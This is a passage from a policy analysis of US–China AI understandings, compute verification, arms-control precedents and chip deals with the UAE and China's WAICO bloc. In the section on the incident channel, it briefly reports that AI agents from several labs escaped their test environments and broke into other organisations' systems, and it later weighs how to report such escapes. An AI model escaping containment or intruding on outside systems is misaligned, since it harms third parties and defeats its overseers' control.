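Some experts sound more optimistic about verification than others, partly because they assume different amounts of access. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that inspectors could verify many agreements without speculative technology, even on pessimistic assumptions. Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research before they can be used, but that more physical access can often replace missing technology. These conclusions are compatible if governments let inspectors into their data centres.

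In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that they expected a determined state to get around monitoring built into chips or attached to them until engineers made substantial progress. Work since then has made only some of that progress. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running computations on one rack of Nvidia chips, while a frontier data centre has thousands of racks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms for checking limits on research. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) was still urging the US government to set up test facilities and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.

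The people behind Plan A are more confident. According to Astral Codex Ten, they think that technology to monitor declared data centres could be ready in one to two years, and that customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. One to two years looks optimistic for a device that has to resist a hostile government, since other people need time to try to break it. The 98.5 percent figure is well above the 78 percent of chips that Epoch AI has traced to owners from public sources, but governments that can demand sales records should do better than outside researchers.

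The missing 1.5 percent would also matter more if it all belonged to the follower. If China had hidden another 1.5 percent of the world's chips, Plan A's starting ratio would be 8.4 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, and China's hidden stock would be almost a fifth of its declared stock. Alexander reads the figure as 1.5 percent of each country's own chips, which would hardly change the ratio. He reports that a secret project using that 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

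### Why inspections cost the parties different amounts

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove a state's compliance without revealing so much that it endangers that state, and that rivals can seldom manage both. They found this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in great-power rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Anything inspectors learned about Iraq's defences, for example, could have helped the United States to bomb them.

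In AI, the leader has more technical secrets to lose. Suppose engineers shield a re-running machine so that only one kilobit a second can leak out. Stealing a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but a page of text explaining a better training method would get out in under half a minute. Interviews and code reviews expose this kind of knowledge even more directly. An inspector who counts chips learns nothing about algorithms, and one who limits the connections between chips learns very little. The leader should therefore prefer these two methods and resist the others.

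Secrecy matters more to a closed society than to an open one. Epoch AI builds its catalogue of data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images, and American companies produce far more permits and documents than Chinese companies do. China can therefore learn much about American compute from public sources, while the United States would need inspections to learn the same about China. Similarly, in the Vienna talks, the East called negotiated verification an excuse for Western spying and suggested that satellites were enough. A chip count in China would reveal smuggled chips and any shortage that Beijing would rather hide.

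A clause protecting whistleblowers in both countries would also have unequal effects. An American engineer who reported a secret project could turn to lawyers, journalists and members of Congress, while a Chinese engineer would risk prison. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own state, but no treaty can make the risks equal in both countries.

An evaluator should therefore count inspections as part of what each party gives and gets. Identical access could reveal the United States' methods and compromise China's privacy, and neither loss would appear in a list of matching duties. Broad access to chip counts with strict protection for code would probably suit both parties best. China would give up more information than it received, so it could reasonably ask for something extra in return.

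### Detecting a violation in time

American negotiators never demanded that inspectors catch every violation. When the Senate considered the INF Treaty in 1988, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant breach of the limits in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit. In 1992 James Baker, the secretary of state, added that monitoring should pick up patterns of small violations that posed no immediate threat.

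The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a "significant quantity" as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is roughly what a country might need for a first bomb. For material that is ready for use in a weapon, the agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month.

Nobody has agreed on such numbers for AI, but the figures above give a rough one. Gan assumes that a follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. To complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in that time, a secret project would need about 48,000 H100s. Satellites reliably find projects well below this size if nobody hides them, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden project of this size.

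The number of chips needed would also shrink if the compute required for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, a trend that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, 48,000 chips become 16,000 after one year and fewer than 10,000 after about 17 months. Inspection methods that were good enough at signing would then be too weak even against a site that nobody had tried to hide. The estimate leaves out the compute for experiments, which would make a real project bigger and easier to find. It also assumes that a 2025 model is dangerous, and a government worried only about more capable models could accept a higher number.

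For other obligations, compute is the wrong measure. If a state publishes the weights of a dangerous model after promising not to, everyone can see the violation within minutes, but nobody can recall the copies. An agreement that depends on such a promise therefore needs safeguards before release, such as joint tests of the model.

For a ratio clause, a violation is significant once it changes whether the complying party still wants the deal. With B's five hidden units, the true ratio is 5 to 1. That is harmless if A would accept any advantage above 4 to 1, but a serious breach if A needs at least 6 to 1. In the second case, inspectors whose estimates of B's total range from 12 to 20 could not tell A whether the breach had happened.

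### Terms that survive the measurement error

Evaluators should prefer terms that stay balanced despite measurement error. They can test this by calculating the outcome at both ends of the range and checking whether the verdict changes. In the two-state example, suppose B declares 15 units but actually has 12 or 20. Under the cut, inspectors watch B scrap half of the declared amount. Under the cap, B builds up to the limit and keeps any hidden units.

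| Draft | A's advantage on paper | If B really has 12 | If B really has 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 30 units | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Cut by half | 6.7 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Freeze | 6.7 to 1 | 8.3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Swap | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |

The cut and the freeze give the same ratio on paper, but the cut is much more sensitive to a wrong baseline, because hidden units become a larger share of what remains. If A insists on at least 4.5 to 1, the freeze meets that requirement at both ends of the range, while the cut fails at one end. An equal cap is the easiest to defend politically, as the arms control treaties suggest, but it leaves the least room for error. When two states are level, a small hidden stock is enough to put one ahead, whereas a leader with a big advantage can be wrong about the follower's total and still be ahead.

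Under the swap, A adds no compute and B stops publishing its best models, so nobody has to know how much compute B has. Breaches would be easy to see, because A's new data centres would be large and B's published models would be public. The swap is also the draft that fails item-by-item reciprocity, so a negotiator who insists on matching obligations may end up with the terms that are hardest to check.

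Negotiators can also turn a question about balance into one about compliance. MIRI's draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites, so an undeclared building with 17 is a violation, whatever the national total. A limit on new chips is similar, because inspectors can watch a few factories without first agreeing on how many chips each country already has. If the parties still want a ratio, they can allow for uncertainty by accepting a range. In the example, A could agree to treat anything from 5 to 1 up to 8.3 to 1 as compliant, and the range could narrow as inspectors learned more about B's stock. A should sign a treaty that promises 6.7 to 1 only if it could accept 5 to 1.

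## Judging what the United States and China have agreed so far

By early December 2026, the presidents of the United States and China had reached four understandings about AI, each a sentence or two long and none in a treaty. Nothing the two countries have agreed about AI so far would require inspectors to count chips.

### What the two governments promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing, but both governments' summaries of the meeting included the promise in almost the same words. The two governments had held official talks on AI that May, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of AI Safety China's newsletter on Chinese AI policy. They did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

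After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to open a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry but not AI. Yet Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, counted the AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements. He wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. China's ambassador in Washington had hinted at a wider agenda, in which the two countries would compete to be safer.

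Bessent told CNBC during the summit that the United States could have "wholesome discussions with the Chinese on AI" because "we are in the lead". He doubted the same talks would happen if China were as far ahead, according to Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the remarks.

The two governments' accounts match best for Xi's visit to Washington in September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next session in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026) quotes nearly identical sentences from the White House, except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence". The White House claimed that both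 presidents had agreed to use this term, but according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

The two governments seem to want different things from the dialogue. On the day of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Hours later, Xi stood next to him and called for AI that is always under human control (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). A few days later, a Chinese spokesman described the dialogue as a path to global rules and wanted the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump had just told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

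The evidence for the fourth understanding is one American official's account. The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi again asked for human control of AI but does not mention military decisions. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" but gave no details.

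### What the promises change

The nuclear promise probably changed neither country's plans. The United States had declared in its 2022 nuclear policy review that it would keep a human involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons, and nobody has shown that China intended otherwise. But China has far fewer warheads, so it has more reason to fear losing them in a surprise attack and, at least in theory, more reason to automate its response. The promise may therefore restrain China slightly more than the United States.

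The promise does not cover AI that detects an attack or recommends a response before a human decides. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whose views the newsletter summarises, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He would add detailed rules on risk assessment and bring in Russia, Britain and France. No outsider could check even the present promise without seeing some of either country's most secret systems.

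The dialogue takes up some officials' time and gives both governments information. Former American officials told Chow, in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), that the talks would show Washington more of China's advances and weaknesses. China also has much to learn, since the most capable models are American. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, writes in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that Chinese leaders probably see an American company rushing out a new model as the most likely source of an uncontrollable AI. Progress has been slow. In May Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but the first session took place in late September.

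The incident channel is the understanding most likely to matter in a crisis. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments had not revealed who would staff the channel, which incidents would require an alert or what would happen after an alert.

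A duty to report incidents would also burden the two countries unequally. In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*, Bharath Reddy of the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution describes how AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems in the months before the September summit. American developers can see much of what users do with their closed models, but if a criminal in a third country misuses a Chinese open-weight model, its developer may never find out. So the United States would have more to report, and China could miss incidents even if it reported honestly.

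How much the November understanding restricts depends on which of Bessent's two descriptions is right. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". For decades, American warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and Chinese warships carry similar ones. Firing these guns automatically would violate the understanding under the first description but not under the second.

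The first description would also restrict the Autonomous Warfare Command that the United States announced in September to expand its use of AI and drones. It would restrict China too. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. The second description would restrict neither country much, since neither is known to plan to let AI start a major operation. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

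| Understanding | Same on paper? | Effect on each country | Gain over no agreement | What could be verified | If one country leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024: human control of nuclear weapons | Yes | Almost none; perhaps slightly more on China | Small: a norm to build on | Nothing directly | No penalty, and the other may not notice |
| May 2026: decision to hold an AI dialogue | Yes, though only China announced it officially | Officials' time | Ends a two-year gap | Whether meetings take place | Both lose information |
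| September 2026: dialogue and incident channel | Yes | The United States probably has more to report | Small in normal times, large in a crisis | Whether an alert followed an incident that became public | Warnings stop when they matter most |
| November 2026: humans in military decisions | Yes, by the American account | From none to large, depending on the wording | Small until the governments define it | Almost nothing | The other can drop the rule too, once it finds out |

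All four understandings satisfy item-by-item reciprocity because both countries make the same promise in each one. They also satisfy overall balance because neither country gives up much. They leave the American lead unchanged, and both countries are probably slightly better off than without them. Standards that disagreed about the invented compute deals agree here because the concessions and gains are so small.

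Trade negotiators at the same September summit had more to exchange, and they agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Officials on both sides also used "reciprocity" to describe the relationship as a whole, but there is no figure for what it means in AI.

Promises that require little of either side may still be a useful start. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, suggested using the nuclear promise as the basis for an official dialogue on military AI. Eighteen months later, the presidents apparently agreed on a broader principle without the dialogue that could have defined its terms. Liao warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A human would then be involved in every decision, as the understanding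 requires, but might have little influence on it.

### Whether chip controls belong in the balance

The United States kept its controls on AI chips out of all four understandings. Roytburg reports that looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September, but Washington issued its new curb on compute rented abroad on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor the Chinese summary of the meeting mentioned chips. Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, though Bessent describes "a paucity of orders" in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

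The controls affect the gap between the countries far more than the understandings do. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites an Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting it abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. If Washington cut off both sources and China could not replace them, China would have about 60 percent of the forecast compute, and an American advantage of 10 to 1 would grow to more than 16 to 1.

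Bessent insists that the promise about military decisions has "nothing to do with competition". In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan says the United States seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. If Cui is right, anyone who evaluates only the shared promises misses most of what is happening between the two countries.

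Comparing an agreement with the no-agreement alternative excludes anything that would be the same in both cases. The November rule followed the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections and a spying controversy around Nvidia, both of which strengthened supporters of tighter controls in Washington. Washington would probably have issued the rule even without an AI dialogue, so an evaluator should leave it out when scoring the four understandings.

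The rule does belong in an evaluation of the trade truce between the two countries, because American restraint on chips and Chinese restraint on minerals are both part of that bargain. China's commerce ministry said that the rule violated understandings between the presidents and warned of countermeasures. A few days later, on 24 November, Beijing nevertheless extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, which American manufacturers need.

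A count of every unilateral measure would also have to include those that favour China. The Center for American Progress points out that in 2026 the United States restricted the release of several Anthropic and OpenAI models but exempted Chinese open-weight models from its framework for testing new models. So American companies face limits in the American market that their Chinese competitors do not.

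The score would have to include chip controls if either government offered to change them in return for a promise about AI. It would also have to include them if an agreement limited compute, because the controls would then affect how much China would give up by accepting the limit. Chip controls already matter for whether the present understandings last, because China could drop the AI dialogue over them. It broke off climate talks with the United States in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, according to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, says that Beijing is being patient for now but has "many options".

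Bessent's remark in May connects the controls to the talks more strongly. If the talks are possible only because the United States leads, the controls that protect that lead also help keep China in the talks. The record is not enough to confirm this, because the United States was also ahead during the two years without talks. Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior partner. The lead may therefore better explain why Washington feels safe talking than why Beijing agreed to talk.

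### Whether to go further

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advises the United States to discuss AI with China but not to sign any formal agreement. It warns that a party may leave an agreement openly after its rivals have built their forces around the limits, as Japan did with the Washington Naval Treaty. A party may also stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly developed biological weapons after signing the 1972 convention banning them. The institute sees both risks in AI because it finds no measurable quantity comparable to warship tonnage and no way to tell a compliant research programme from a cheating one.

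The argument about biological weapons is stronger, but the 1972 convention has no inspectors, so it mainly shows what happens to a ban that nobody checks. Compute is a rough equivalent of tonnage for training runs, but not for research. The institute also objects to having the Treasury lead the talks, noting that when the Biden administration opened discussions with China, Beijing sent diplomats rather than engineers. This criticism applies to the incident channel, where somebody has to judge within hours whether a model has malfunctioned. Otherwise the understandings match the institute's advice, since they are non-binding and concentrate on communication.

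The Center for American Progress wanted the September dialogue to cover "pacing", a deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development. It proposed an emergency line, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, a joint declaration in favour of publishing research on controlling AI, and a statement by the two presidents about losing control of AI. Shortly before the talks, Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". By December the governments had agreed to set up the emergency line and to continue talking, though not specifically about pacing.

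The shared definition may be the most useful of the missing items. In late August, China's state broadcaster published two conditions for the talks: that the two countries separate genuine threats from competition, and that any rules apply equally to American companies. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has already mostly met the second condition by restricting its own developers.

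It also argues that publishing research on controlling AI could benefit the United States even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers might build the methods into open-weight models used worldwide. If so, the United States would not need a matching promise from China. But research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so American companies would give up more by publishing than the paper accounts for.

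Nine days before Xi arrived in Washington, the Atlantic Council published *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), but in the same headline it also advised against counting the two presidents out. In the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), published after the visit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing saw the new working-level contacts as an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders.

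The Chinese experts in the newsletter, writing in May when the dialogue was only a plan, also preferred narrow steps. Xiao called a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and suggested technical exchanges on safety tests and joint exercises for AI emergencies. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted reciprocity to include more than the presidents have specified, with both countries sharing incident reports, methods for evaluating models and the results of attempts to break them. She added that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone.

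Reddy, Xiao, Cai and the Center for American Progress all recommend incident reporting, so the next useful step is deciding which incidents count. If each country had to report every escape from a test environment, American companies would reveal far more than Chinese ones. Requiring reports only of incidents that reach the other country's systems would be more balanced, and each government could check the other's reports against attacks it had detected itself.

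Even this may take a while. The two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". In early December, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) cited reports that progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents was slow, partly because officials in Washington disagreed with one another.

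## Agreements with states that have no frontier AI

Matching obligations mean little in an agreement between the United States and a state with no frontier AI, such as Kenya, because only the United States has frontier AI to limit.

States with frontier AI and states without it usually exchange different things. The stronger state offers money, military protection or access to its technology. The weaker state offers restraint, support against a rival, or resources such as electricity, minerals and investment funds. Its restraint is valuable if the weaker state could otherwise undermine agreements among stronger states, for example by hosting a developer that wants to escape their rules.

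An evaluator can ask whether the weaker state does better under the agreement than under its best alternative, which may be an offer from a rival power. It also matters whether the stronger state's promise is as precise and enforceable as the weaker state's, what happens if the stronger state stops keeping it, and whether the weaker state consented freely.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two classes. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons for now. All other members promise never to acquire any and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promises them help with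 it. It also obliges all members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

People who consider this a fair bargain point out that most members gain more from each other than from the five nuclear-armed members. Ireland, which first proposed such a treaty at the United Nations in 1958, had no plans to build a bomb. It gave up almost nothing by promising not to, and it got binding promises from states that might have built one. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but today there are nine. The treaty is not the only reason, since many states also relied on American or Soviet protection. Finke notes that the inspectors got more control than any earlier voluntary agreement had given an international body.

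India helped to negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then refused to sign it. In 1965 the UN General Assembly had asked for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and Indian diplomats found none in the text. Only the non-nuclear states had to accept inspections, and the duty to disarm had no timetable. The cut-off date also gave a privileged status to China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb two years later. India sought protection against China but got no guarantee it considered reliable. After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, who soon became its foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

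India was right that the two sides' promises are not equally enforceable. If a non-nuclear member breaks its promise, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear powers have vetoes. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the duty to negotiate includes bringing disarmament talks to a conclusion. But when the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, sued Britain for failing to negotiate, the court dismissed the case in 2016 on a procedural ground.

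An unequal Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may have been the only kind possible, because the five nuclear powers would not have disarmed in 1968 and a treaty that let everyone arm would have been pointless. Compared with no agreement, the treaty was a good deal for Ireland and a bad one for India, which had a hostile nuclear neighbour. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology, at Washington's urging, exempted India from their rule against supplying states that do not accept full inspections. India thus got much of the peaceful technology that other states had received for giving up the bomb, which made their bargain look worse.

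*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar treaty for AI, under which only states with an approved system of regulation could import advanced chips. A permanent capability limit would become outdated, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. If a state promised in 2026 never to train a model as good as that year's best, then by 2028, on the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, it would be renouncing a model that took a ninth as much compute to train as in 2026 and that its neighbours might consider ordinary software.

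### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries a promise they could better enforce. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the ozone-destroying chemicals per person each year could delay compliance by ten years. China and India still stayed out at first, because they had few refrigerators but expected to have many, and the substitutes would make these more expensive.

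China and India had a strong bargaining position over the Montreal Protocol because they could have undone it. They had about 1.9 billion people between them, so if CFC use had risen to 0.3 kilograms per person, they would have used over half a million tonnes a year, around half of world use in 1986. This would have cancelled the 50 percent cut that the rich countries had accepted.

In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed on a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. They planned $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty had already given developing countries extra time to phase out the chemicals, but that alone had not persuaded China and India, so many people credit the fund with the treaty's near-universal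 membership. But members had also agreed to stop trading in the chemicals with outsiders, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. We cannot tell from the evidence how much of the effect came from the money and how much from this threat.

The recipients also have a say over the money. Seven rich and seven developing countries run the fund, and if they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a majority in each group.

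### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) trains no frontier models, but it has cheap energy and some of the world's largest investment funds. In May 2025 it signed an AI agreement with the United States, and each government published its own summary, which mostly listed what that government would receive. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the Emirates promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as" those in the Emirates. They would also bring their national security rules closer to American ones and prevent the diversion of American technology. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) lists a 1-gigawatt data centre, part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, and easier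 Emirati investment in the United States. It does not mention the pledge on American data centres.

Neither summary includes a figure for the number of chips. The figure of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year came from anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

The matching pledge resembles item-by-item reciprocity, but the Emirates pay on both sides. If they build a gigawatt at home, they also have to finance a gigawatt in the United States. In return, Washington gives them permission to buy. The pledge is also imprecise, because it has no published deadline and a loan to a data centre that an American company would have built anyway seems to count. The wider Emirati promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years calls for similar caution, because it comes to $140 billion a year, while the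 White House put all Emirati direct investment in the country in 2023 at $35 billion.

Chip exports started slowly. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов*, a Russian trade report, describes licences from November 2025 that allowed buyers in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia up to 35,000 Nvidia systems each, 7 percent of the rumoured yearly figure. In January 2026 G42, the main Emirati AI company, was still waiting for its first delivery.

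In July 2026, the United States changed its rules to let the Emirati government and approved companies buy advanced chips without a licence, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has this status. The Commerce Department called the rule consistent with the 2025 framework. Neither summary from 2025 mentioned military help, but that help seems to have been the deciding factor. By the time the rule changed, the Emirates had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran alongside the United States. After the war began, Emirati officials lobbied the White House again and found it more receptive, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

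G42 and its cloud company, Core42, will have to apply again to keep the new access unless they become American companies by 6 April 2027. Their approval lapses automatically on that date unless the Department of Commerce gives notice, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. People familiar with the discussions say G42 plans to become a mostly American-owned company. The Emirates would then have the data centres on their soil but would not control the company they had built up to use them.

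The Emirates are probably still better off under the agreement than with their best alternative. Huawei has tried to sell them AI chips, but it has far fewer to offer than Nvidia. G42 reportedly had to cut its ties with China to get American technology, so the Emirates have lost some of their ability to play one supplier off against the other.

The main risk to the United States is placing a huge amount of compute abroad. The 5-gigawatt cluster could run about five million H100s, nearly twice ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute available to Chinese companies. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that being a good partner against Iran does not show that the Emirates can keep a data centre secure. Washington obtained investment, loyalty and security rules, but no restraint in developing AI, and the published summaries do not limit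 what anyone may train at the site.

### Benefits in return for safety commitments

Researchers have proposed deals in which the weaker state mainly offers restraint. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis suggest that leading states could make access to AI conditional on common safety rules. The leading states could share computing power and expertise, access to finished models, or profits.

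Computing power helps a state develop its own AI, but can also spread dangerous capabilities. Access to finished models is easier to arrange, but it can leave the recipient dependent on a foreign supplier, which may use that dependence to apply pressure. Money is the most flexible of the three, but a state that receives only money still has little influence over the technology.

A benefit must also be something the recipient could not get anyway. People have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times in more than 150 countries, and Clare and colleagues concede that the market may spread much of AI's value without any agreement. If a health ministry can download a model six months behind the frontier, it has little reason to accept inspections in exchange for a discount on a better one. It might accept them in exchange for chips, or for early access to tools that defend hospitals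 against AI-assisted hacking. Clare and colleagues expect defensive tools to have fewer downsides than most benefits.

The most useful commitments a weaker state could make would be to register its chips, refuse to host forbidden training runs and admit inspectors. MIRI's draft treaty needs every country to do all of this, because its limits on unmonitored chips apply everywhere. A fund like the Montreal Protocol's could pay the extra cost for poorer members. That would probably be cheap compared with frontier AI, and the money would go to a specific task that inspectors can check.

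*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan for an international body that certifies whether states enforce agreed standards. To be certified, a state would also have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the United States and China both joined, most countries would find it very hard to stay out. The trade rule would work like the Montreal Protocol's, but without a fund, weaker states would have to pay for their own compliance.

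### China's offer

China is the obvious alternative for a state that dislikes American terms. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reported that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI among WAICO's functions.

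Members seem to give up little in return for a modest offer. Beijing pledged 5,000 training and research places for developing countries over five years, Asia Times reports. Even if all of these went to the 37 members other than China, each would get an average of about 27 a year. At the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, Iran called for affordable, non-discriminatory access to computing power and models, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran would have had less reason to ask if membership already provided that access.

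Open models are worth more to these states than the training places, but no treaty promises them. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* notes that neither Xi's speech at the launch nor the official announcements explicitly committed China to open models. Companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish their weights because it helps them win users while they are behind. The paper expects this incentive to weaken if they catch up, and cites reports that Beijing is already restricting foreign access to its most advanced weights. Running a downloaded model also requires chips, and large models require many. China's offer can therefore replace American models for many purposes, but not American chips.

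Even a modest offer improves the weaker state's bargaining position. The United States has its own coalition, Pax Silica. Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* describes it as an effort to secure the AI supply chain. A government that both WAICO and Pax Silica want can ask more of each. Many of WAICO's members also object to export controls. Roytburg reports that Pakistan warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Anyone who proposes an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty will have to answer that objection.

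### If the stronger state stops delivering

The weaker state often fulfills its side of the agreement first, by closing a factory, cutting ties with a rival or paying for a building. Its options vary widely if the stronger state then fails to deliver.

| Arrangement | What the weaker state may already have given up | What it can do if deliveries stop |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Years in which it could have built weapons | Leave on three months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
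| Montreal Protocol | Factories that used the old chemicals | Notify the other members, who cannot start penalties until they have met to decide |
| US–UAE arrangement | Investment, Chinese suppliers, perhaps control of G42 | Keep using the chips it has; the published summaries contain no remedy |
| Access to a closed foreign model | Whatever safety rules it accepted | Look for another supplier, possibly the same day |
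| Open-weight models | Little or nothing | Keep using the downloaded model but miss later ones |

The Montreal Protocol's provision for late aid is worth copying. The treaty recognizes that developing countries' ability to comply depends on the promised money and technology. A country that cannot comply because this help has not arrived can notify the treaty's secretariat, and cannot then be penalized until at least the next meeting of the members. An AI agreement could similarly suspend a state's duty to admit inspectors or limit training if its chips or funding were late. The United States would probably resist such a clause because it wants security rules to stay in force regardless of deliveries.

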